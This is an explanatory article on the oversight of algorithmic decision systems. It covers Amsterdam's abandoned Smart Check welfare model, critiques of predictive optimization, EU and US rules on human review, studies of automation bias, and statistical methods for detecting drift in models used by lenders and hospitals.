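Amsterdam designed Smart Check with this scandal in mind. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while catching as many errors as before. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation based on access to the model and the city's own tests. The city had left out nationality and gender, chosen a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and hired outside reviewers. It had also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project. A high score could lead only to an investigation by a person.

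The first version left out nationality, but in tests on past cases it still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, probably because other inputs were related to background. The developers reduced this gap by reweighting the training records.

The city then piloted Smart Check on real applications. The model flagged more people than the existing process did and was no better at finding those who merited investigation. It was also biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The city abandoned the model after the pilot.

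A pilot can measure group differences only roughly. Suppose a city tests a model on 400 women and 400 men whose applications are all correct, and the model flags 20% of the women and 16% of the men. The margin of error on that four-point gap is more than five points, so the gap could be due to chance. But Amsterdam did not have to settle whether the new bias was real, because the model had failed at its main purpose, which was to reduce the number of investigations.

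This is the only one of the four cases in which the organisation compared the model with its existing process on live cases before relying on it. Tests on held-out data had suggested that reweighting had largely solved the fairness problem, and only the pilot showed that the improvement did not carry over to new applicants.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue that failures like these result from how organisations build such systems. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. This definition excludes forecasts of house prices and weather, as well as systems that apply hand-written rules. The exclusion of hand-written rules matters for the Dutch case because one such rule caused much of the damage.

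They identify seven flaws, which the following examples from their work illustrate.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | A school offers tutoring to a pupil who is likely to leave only because the family is moving |
| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | ImpactPro, a US health tool, predicts a patient's costs, which can be low because the patient has poor access to care |
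| The training data differ from the cases in use | Courts across the US use a risk tool built from a small sample of defendants in Ohio |
| Individual lives are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs nearly matches COMPAS, a criminal risk tool with access to 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated tool can't give both the same false-positive rate |
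| People can't effectively challenge decisions | Dutch parents had no way to correct false data about them |
| People change their behaviour to suit the model | A proposed kidney-transplant score would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

Developers typically promise accuracy, fairness and lower costs. Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws undermine all these promises. For example, a proper appeals process needs staff, which uses up some of the money that automation was supposed to save. They also argue that better engineering can't remove the flaws, which arise from steps every developer must take, such as choosing an outcome to predict. They conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default, and that its developer should have to show why it isn't harmful. At present, they write, civil society has to show that a system is harmful.

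To test this, Wang and colleagues closely examined eight of the 47 cases they had found in 387 documents. The eight include Upstart's lending model, COMPAS and a tool that screens families for child-protection investigations. They report concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in each. Most of the documents were the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", a page of results from the technology site Rest of World, relevant papers from a major machine-learning conference, and descriptions of contests and datasets on Kaggle.

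This sample can't show how common the flaws are. Newspapers write about algorithms mostly when something has gone wrong, and the researchers chose widely used systems that made serious decisions. They also drew their list of flaws partly from past controversies, so it isn't surprising to find those flaws in well-known systems. On the other hand, they considered only systems still in use, which excludes any that had failed badly enough to be withdrawn. Some of the evidence is only circumstantial, often because the developer had disclosed little.

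Even if all eight systems in a random sample had a particular flaw, up to 31% of such systems could still be free of it, at 95% confidence.

The general claim therefore depends on the argument that the flaws are unavoidable, which is convincing for some of them. Lenders can't observe creditworthiness directly, for example, so they must predict a stand-in. But how much this matters varies widely. Missed payments over twelve months may be a reasonable stand-in for the losses a lender cares about, whereas the cost of past treatment can be a very poor one for how ill somebody is. Finding a flaw in a system also doesn't show that the flaw outweighs the system's benefits.

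A model's failures don't show that the alternative is better. An organisation that abandons a flawed model will usually return to human judgement or a crude rule, which have flaws too. A loan officer has to judge applicants in a recession she has never experienced, and a simple income limit only approximates need. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement can be inconsistent, costly and biased.

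The proposal to put the burden of proof on developers is easier to defend than the claim about illegitimacy. Developers have the data and can run a pilot, while a rejected applicant may not even know that a model was involved. Requiring evidence before deployment also doesn't assume that most systems fail. Amsterdam effectively accepted this burden and found that it couldn't meet it. But the amount of evidence should depend on the stakes. It would be wasteful to demand as much from a school that uses a model to offer extra tutoring as from a court that uses one to detain people.

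### Counting the systems that work

None of these cases shows how often comparable systems run without trouble. Suppose investigators find ten systems that failed seriously in a decade. That is one in ten if organisations were running 100 such systems, but one in a thousand if they were running 10,000. A city deciding whether to adopt a model would want to know the failure rate, which it can't calculate from reports of failures without knowing how many systems were in use.

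Case reports miss failures that nobody discovers. Zillow's losses became public within months because, as a listed company, it had to report what its houses were worth. No accounting rule requires an insurer to report how many days of necessary care it refused. The absence of a scandal is therefore weak evidence that a system works, especially if the people it harms cannot compare their treatment with anyone else's.

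To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to audit a random sample of all the systems in use, including the unremarkable ones. Some governments, including Amsterdam's, publish registers of the algorithms they use. A register could supply the list to sample from, but someone would still have to check the outcomes, as Amsterdam did in its pilot.

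## Human review: legal duties and experimental results

People could overrule the model in all four cases, but they clearly used that power to prevent harm only in Amsterdam. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States still rely heavily on human review to protect people from bad automated decisions.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online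 credit application as an example. In Europe, the invented lender's 4,000 monthly refusals would therefore fall under the article.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered whether the article applies when a lender buys its forecasts from another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman known as OQ to a third party, which then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data about her and erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret and argued that its clients made the decisions.

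The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers with low scores in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation. The bank could not give one either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. By this reasoning, Article 22 still applies to the score if an employee signs each refusal but nearly always follows the score. The ruling doesn't specify how often she would have to disagree with it.

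The European Commission has proposed revising Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the revision would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among EU governments appeared to drop this change. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing article applies until those talks finish.

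The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable those people to understand a system's limits, stay aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override the output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't require anyone to review each case, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

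These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Models that score consumers' creditworthiness belong to the first group. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* says that responsibility for automation bias is divided asymmetrically between the developers and users of these systems. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the bank or hospital using the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

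In the United States, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, bars a health insurer from refusing a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary until its medical director has individually reviewed the refusal. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". An earlier version of the bill would have banned AI from making such refusals, but the final law doesn't mention AI. Insurers can still approve claims automatically, so the law requires human review only where a mistake could deny someone treatment.

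None of these three provisions sets a minimum time for a review or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

### A century of contests between experts and rules

Researchers have compared experts with statistical rules since the 1920s, and the rules have usually matched or beaten the experts. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews this evidence and reinterprets the book that made it famous, psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954).

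In a study published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men who came before the Illinois parole board a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess also used a cutoff of ten points to compare his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When the score predicted that a man would keep to the terms of his parole, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the score gave a prediction for everyone.

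In a later review of 136 such comparisons, Grove and colleagues (2000) found that the rule was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46%, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 48 comparisons and found the rule more accurate in 52%, the two roughly level in 38%, and the experts more accurate in 10%.

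This gives organisations that want to save money a strong reason to leave out human review. If a loan officer predicts default no better than the model does, paying her to review its forecasts may not be worthwhile.

### Why the scoring favours the rule

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge forecasts by their average score. Take all the cases with the same recorded data, and let *q* be the share of them in which the event happens. If a forecaster gives each of these cases a probability *p*, the group's Brier score (lower is better) is

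*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

As with the squared error of temperature forecasts, only the second term depends on the forecast, so the best choice is *p* = *q*, the rate for the group. A statistical rule estimates this rate from past records. Recht shows that under any other scoring method too, the rate is the only information about the cases that affects the best prediction.

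Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and ten of them will default. A rule that gives each one a 10% risk scores 0.09. If a loan officer follows a hunch that is unrelated to who defaults, and gives half of them 5% and the other half 15%, she scores 0.0925. But she may know something that isn't in the files, for example that half the applicants work for a company about to close. If she correctly gives those applicants 18% and the others 2%, she scores 0.0836 and beats the rule.

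Meehl's own example of such knowledge is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice facts like this that a formula doesn't include. He proposed recording each time clinicians claim to have spotted an exception, and ignoring such claims if they turn out to be less accurate than the table.

Recht's proof has an important limit, because *q* is the rate among the cases being judged, which nobody knows until afterwards. The rule can be based only on the rate in past cases, and Recht warns that statistical rules quickly become outdated without constant maintenance. Meehl's comparisons also gave the expert and the rule the same information, whereas a loan officer may hear of a factory closing months before the resulting defaults appear in the lender's data.

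Recht adds that a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out, and that people who routinely defer to software can lose their expertise. If a lender hands every routine case to a model, its reviewers may therefore, after some years, no longer be good at spotting unusual cases.

### Judges who override the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang applied a test much like Meehl's to American bail judges, who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. To address the problem of selective labels, the researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

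"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" reports that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. This smaller group seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to highly salient events.

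A court that stopped all judges from overriding the algorithm would probably predict misconduct better on average, but it would also lose the good overrides. To keep them, it would have to find out which judges make them, and few courts keep the necessary records. Judges may also override for reasons that accuracy in predicting misconduct doesn't capture, such as a defendant's sick child.

### Experiments with people and models together

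Comparing a person with a rule doesn't show how the person performs after seeing the rule's output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

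People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as most reviewers of automated decisions do. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19, which could have been due to chance.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

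| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a real review from a fake one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

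A company whose pipeline already runs without review should compare the reviewed pipeline with the model alone. For the hotel reviews, a manager who looked only at people's results would see an improvement from 55% to 69%, even though the model alone scored four points higher than the reviewers who used it.

Results varied enormously between the experiments behind these averages, and many participants were students or online workers whose mistakes had few consequences for them. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because picking the better of two measured results tends to overstate how good it really is (the optimizer's curse). The gain in tasks where people were better is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias.

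The same researchers have since built a version of their analysis that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Almost all the studies are new, so the agreement with the earlier analysis is impressive. However, this version excludes simple predictive models, the type most lenders use, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

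The two analyses had different results on explanations. In the first, telling people why the AI gave its answer made no significant difference. In the second, people gained more from the AI when its answers came with explanations, though the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

### When the model is wrong

Researchers can test whether reviewers catch wrong outputs, which averages over right and wrong outputs don't show, by giving them a model deliberately made worse. Jabbour and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 US hospital clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by about three percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians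 which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model recovered only about two points, which could have been chance.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

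The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it can't show how the doctors would have done by themselves. But they had far more preparation than a notice on a screen would give, which suggests that the AI Act's duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias may not be enough.

Reviewers may catch an even smaller share of a good model's errors, because a long run of correct outputs gives them less reason to look closely. In the Pakistani trial, half the advice given to the affected doctors was wrong, a much higher error rate than a good model would have. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in a simulated baggage check. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

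### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers can correct the model's errors, but they can also spoil its correct outputs. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but also overturns 28.5 of the 950 correct outputs. This raises the total from 50 errors to 58.5, an error rate of 5.85%.

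Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. This reviewer would have to catch more than 57% of the errors, or overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct outputs. Equally, she would help if the model were worse:

| Share wrong before review | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Correct outputs spoiled per 1,000 | Share wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 28.5 | 5.85% |
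| 20% | 80 | 24 | 14.4% |
| 50% | 200 | 15 | 31.5% |

Her review has no net effect when the model is wrong about 7% of the time. As an organisation improves its model, reviewers who used to help may therefore start to do harm, and the organisation won't notice unless it measures *c* and *s*.

Counting errors is fair only if all errors cost the same. At the invented lender, an officer with the same abilities might review the 6,000 applicants whom the model approves each month. If she refuses 40% of the 120 who would default and 3% of the 5,880 who would repay, she stops 48 bad loans and about 176 good ones. Nearly four out of five of her overrides are mistakes, yet she saves the lender $273,600 in losses and costs it about $53,000 in profit. It's doubtful that any officer could be this good, because the applicants she refuses would have to default at more than ten times the average rate. But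 before counting her salary, the lender would come out ahead if that rate were above 5%, its break-even point. This calculation doesn't include the harm to applicants she wrongly refuses.

Time limits what any reviewer can do. A reviewer with 1,000 cases and eight hours has 29 seconds for each case if she takes no breaks. The loan officer who needs ten minutes to read a file could read 48 in that time. If the lender picked those 48 at random, they would contain two or three of the model's 50 errors, and she would correct about one.

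Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, says that reviewers at large US health plans cope with such volumes by concentrating on the complex cases, checking the rest for irregularities and approving them as a batch. The system then records a name and a time. Knight wrote the article for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in the problem, and gives no figures on how common the practice is. The Arizona law would not allow a medical director to refuse claims without judging each one independently, but an insurer's log might look much the same whether or not the director had done so.

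### Does oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks many oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its model by saying that an official makes the final decision, and the official gets the blame when something goes wrong. The Dutch tax office could have defended its model this way, although its officials couldn't see the reasons for the scores.

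Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject both. This resembles the demand by Wang and colleagues that developers show that their systems aren't harmful, but it also covers the people who oversee those systems.

Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes. OQ wanted SCHUFA to erase data she believed was wrong, and people in her position need someone with the authority to look at their evidence. A court or a newspaper can question an official about a decision in ways it can't question a model. Review can also help with cases unlike any in the training data, such as an applicant whose file lists the debts of a stranger with the same name.

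The reply is convincing for appeals, because errors are probably more common among appealed decisions than among all decisions, as with UnitedHealth's refusals. If half the appealed decisions are wrong, the reviewer in the table reduces the error rate from 50% to 31.5%, even though she raises it when she reviews every decision. Appellants also often bring documents that the model never had, which should increase the share of errors she catches. But appeals help only those who make them, and people who are ill or in debt may not have the energy to appeal.

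The reply is a weaker defence of routine approval of every case. A signature makes an employee formally accountable, but it's unfair to hold her responsible for a decision she had 29 seconds to consider. The need to catch unusual cases justifies review only if the reviewer can recognise them, which is hard when her screen shows the same fields that the model used. Green's critique is therefore strongest against routine approval, which is also the cheapest kind of review for organisations to provide.

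### What a useful reviewer needs

To be useful, a reviewer needs information that the model doesn't have. If she has only the same data, her forecasts will probably be less accurate than the model's, for reasons shown by the formula for the Brier score. She might phone the applicant, examine the patient or read a letter that the model doesn't use. It also helps if she forms her own view before seeing the model's forecast. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by making them choose an answer first. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though participants liked them less.

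The reviewer needs enough time to use that information, so an organisation has to base her caseload on how long a proper review takes. If it can't spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 applications, it could give her 500, selecting appeals or cases where the model's confidence is low.

The reviewer also needs real authority to overrule the model. The AI Act's right to override a system would be of little use to an employee with a target like the one UnitedHealth's staff reportedly had. An organisation can check whether reviewers have this authority by looking at what happens to those who often disagree with the model.

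Feedback is the condition that organisations most easily neglect. A loan officer who overturns an approval never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so she can't tell whether her overrides help, as those of only 10% of the judges did. The lender could find out by granting a small random sample of the loans she wants to refuse. It could also measure how many errors she catches by adding outputs it knows are wrong to her queue and removing them before they take effect. If she caught 20 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate would be roughly 26% to 54%, which is entirely below the 57% she needs in the worked example.

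## Monitoring: detecting that a forecast has gone wrong

A lender that can't review every case can still monitor the pipeline as a whole, by comparing recent inputs, forecasts, actions and outcomes with those from a period when the model worked well. Engineers call the changes they look for *drift*. The comparisons that give the quickest answers are also the weakest evidence that the forecasts have gone wrong. For the invented lender, the signals would arrive roughly like this:

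| What the lender watches | A fault it could reveal | Earliest useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or altered inputs | A credit bureau's new file format turns unknown debts into zeros | Minutes to a day |
| Spread of inputs | An advertising campaign attracts applicants with short credit histories | Days to weeks |
| Spread of forecasts | The average risk estimate drops from 2% to 1.4% | Days |
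| Actions | The share of approvals jumps, or the software pays out a loan twice | Days |
| Early repayments | More borrowers miss a payment in their first three months | About four months |
| Outcomes | Defaults rise from 2% to 3% | More than a year |

Simple rules, such as a limit on the share of blank fields, catch many input faults. Actions are also easy to monitor. With about 330 applications a day, the share the lender approves will mostly vary between 55% and 65% by chance. If it reaches 75% one day, someone should find out why before the lender pays out the loans.

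*Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, by Baier and Dragiev, describes monitoring for a company that forecasts which online shoppers will fail to pay after delivery. A software update might start sending prices in cents instead of euros, and unpaid bills would reveal the mistake only weeks later. Baier and Dragiev recommend regularly comparing each input's values in the latest requests with its values in the training data. In their simulation, comparisons based on 10 requests showed large differences even when nothing had changed, while those based on 1,000 were slow to reveal a real change. Some inputs also vary with the time of day, so the company should compare this afternoon's values with those from past afternoons.

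A fault can also leave the spread of an input unchanged. If another team stops updating a table of customers' past orders, the model keeps receiving old values that look normal. Checking the time of the table's last update would catch this.

### Comparing old and new inputs

Lenders often compare inputs using the *population stability index*, or PSI. An analyst divides the input's values into bins and finds the share of cases in each bin, *e* in the old data and *a* in the new. The index adds up one term for each bin:

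PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose the share of the lender's borrowers with short credit histories rises from 10% to 40%, and the share with long ones falls from 90% to 60%. The PSI is 0.3 × ln 4 + (−0.3) × ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.54. By convention, a PSI above 0.2 is a significant shift. If the share with short histories rises only to 20%, the PSI is 0.08, which is too low to trigger an alert, although defaults would rise from 2% to 2.5% at the rates used earlier. The PSI measures how much the mix of borrowers has changed, and a model that forecasts both groups correctly can remain accurate even at 0.54.

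Small samples produce false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring 14 inputs with no real change. With 50 cases a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 cases it did so on 29 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. This is partly because, with ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18. The invented lender could therefore calculate PSI daily for all its applicants, but not for a broker who brings in ten borrowers a day.

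Singh also shifted people's recorded ages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected a 20-year shift on up to 90% of days, while a more complex method called maximum mean discrepancy almost never did. These results should be read with some caution. They come from one dataset, and although Singh writes that stricter thresholds greatly reduced false alarms, the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without the stricter thresholds.

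Monitoring more inputs creates more false alarms. A lender that tests 200 inputs for shifts every day at the 1% significance level will get about two false alarms a day when nothing has changed. If the inputs are independent, only 13% of days will have none. Dividing the 1% threshold by 200 (a Bonferroni correction) reduces this to about one false alarm every hundred days, but the lender then needs about twice as many applications to detect the same shift with the same reliability.

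### Harmful shifts and harmless ones

An alarm about a real change is still a waste of time if the change doesn't affect accuracy. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared detectors on 14 real shifts, counting a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. They also tested their own method, CALD, on TabPFN and a similar pretrained model, TabICL. CALD briefly trains the last part of the model to contradict its own forecasts on new cases while staying right about old, labelled ones. This is usually easier if the new cases are unfamiliar. Averaging their published rates over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts gives these results:

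| What the detector uses | Harmful batches that set it off | Harmless batches that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new cases (maximum mean discrepancy) | 94% | 17% |
| The model's confidence in its top answer | 95% | 45% |
| Distance from typical old cases (relative Mahalanobis) | 65% | 61% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no other detector matches CALD's balance. But its average advantage over simply monitoring the model's confidence is modest, and disappears with TabPFN. They also tuned CALD using data they knew had shifted, which a lender wouldn't have. One of the harmless shifts, involving credit-card default, lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. CALD raised an alarm on every batch from this shift with TabPFN and on about a quarter with TabICL. The tests used separate batches of 128 cases, so they don't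 measure how late an alarm would come.

In one study, a detector caught some real changes in hospital data and missed others. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, studied a model that forecasts deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector checked the model's forecasts for changes without using outcomes. It flagged changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, after which the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It did not flag an upgrade to a heart test at two other hospitals. It also missed the COVID-19 pandemic when it analysed the whole period together, but with a rolling 14-day window it detected a shift in April 2020, during the first lockdown.

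### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

If a model is well calibrated, its users can estimate from its forecasts how many mistakes it will make. For example, a lender first checks calibration on old loans, then adds up the default probabilities of this month's approved applicants. If 6,000 applicants have an average forecast of 2.4%, the lender should expect 144 bad loans. It can make this estimate a year before the outcomes arrive.

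The method assumes that the forecasts are still calibrated. If a recession raises the true default rate to 3% while forecasts stay at 2%, the lender will expect 120 defaults and get 180. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that such estimates become unreliable just when an organisation most needs them. In his simulations with about 590,000 payment transactions, monitoring without labels caught every change in the inputs but missed concept shift when the inputs stayed the same, as theory predicts.

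Other methods replace this assumption with a different one. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to recognise when the first is likely to be badly wrong. This works only if the first model's errors still follow a pattern that the second has learned. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) reviews several such methods and notes that none works without assumptions.

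Reweighting old records assumes that the population has changed but the data pipeline still works. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with a model that forecasts which subscribers will leave a music service. When listeners became less active, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01. When a simulated fault set half the users' activity to zero, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. Reweighting treated those users as inactive and likely to leave, although many were still listening as usual.

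Their remedy is to reproduce the known fault on old, labelled records, then reweight these to match the new population. They tried this with simulated missing inputs on loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. The average error in estimating accuracy was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for reweighting alone and 6.7 for assuming no change. The small gain over reweighting alone required knowing which fault had occurred. In a 12-week example where labels arrived 37 days late, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in a week when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

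### Waiting for outcomes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 2% to 3%, at 5% significance, the lender needs about 3,800 labelled loans from each of the two periods. (The earlier figure of 1,400 assumed that the lender knew the old rate exactly and tested only for a rise.) The lender makes 3,800 loans in 19 days but then waits twelve months for their outcomes. By then it has made nearly 76,000 loans at the higher default rate, with about 760 extra defaults. Each extra default turns a $300 profit into a $5,700 loss, so together they cost about $4.5 million.

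The lender can shorten the wait by tracking missed payments in the first few months of each loan. Suppose half of all defaulters miss a payment within three months, so that the rise in defaults from 2% to 3% first appears as a rise in early missed payments from 1% to 1.5%. Detecting this smaller change takes about 7,750 loans from each period, but the lender would have them after 4.3 months, when the extra loss is about $1.5 million. The early warning will be weaker if a recession mostly affects borrowers who lose their jobs later in the year.

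### Tests that can be read every day

Checking an ordinary test repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the lender runs an independent test at the 5% level every day for 30 days, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. A *sequential test* remains valid however often it is checked, and can be built as a series of fair bets.

The lender starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the default rate has risen from 2% to 3%. Whenever it learns the outcome of a loan, it multiplies its money by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, if the borrower defaulted, and by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, if the borrower repaid. If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

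0.02 × (0.03/0.02) + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1

so the bets are fair. According to Ville's inequality, a result in probability, someone making fair bets has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The lender can therefore check its imaginary money every day and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the rate is 3% from the start, it will need about 1,400 outcomes on average, or about a week's loans. The test doesn't shorten the year's wait for those outcomes.

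A simple test of this kind reacts slowly if the change comes late. While the default rate stays at 2%, the lender gradually loses money on its bets, and a month's outcomes typically shrink its $1 to about a thousandth of a cent. If the rate then rises to 3%, the lender needs about 6,700 more outcomes to detect the change. Newer tests reduce this delay. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) tested a new detector on images that became corrupted after 8,000 normal ones. The detector caught 82% of these changes within 100 images, while two older sequential tests caught none that quickly.

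Ville's inequality also requires the bets to be fair while nothing is wrong, and real data may violate this condition. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) ran a sequential test on five real forecasting datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity, while software continually corrected the models. The test assumed the errors were exchangeable, meaning their order carried no information. It should have raised a false alarm in at most about 7 of 135 runs, but all 135 had at least one alarm. On artificial data that met the assumption, at most one run in 60 had an alarm.

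Han and Qu also ran the whole pipeline on 60 artificial series with no drift, and all 60 raised alarms, so the pipeline itself must have violated the assumption. Some of the 135 runs may also have contained real changes. On the weather data, the automatic response to repeated alarms made one large error about 12 times worse. The invented lender would face a similar problem, because an employer's closure can make many borrowers default together, even if the long-run default rate hasn't changed.

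*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) illustrates how hard this is to fix. Detectors whose alarm thresholds were set on shuffled records had false-alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two real datasets in their natural order. Setting the thresholds on records in their natural order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all the faults the researchers had added.

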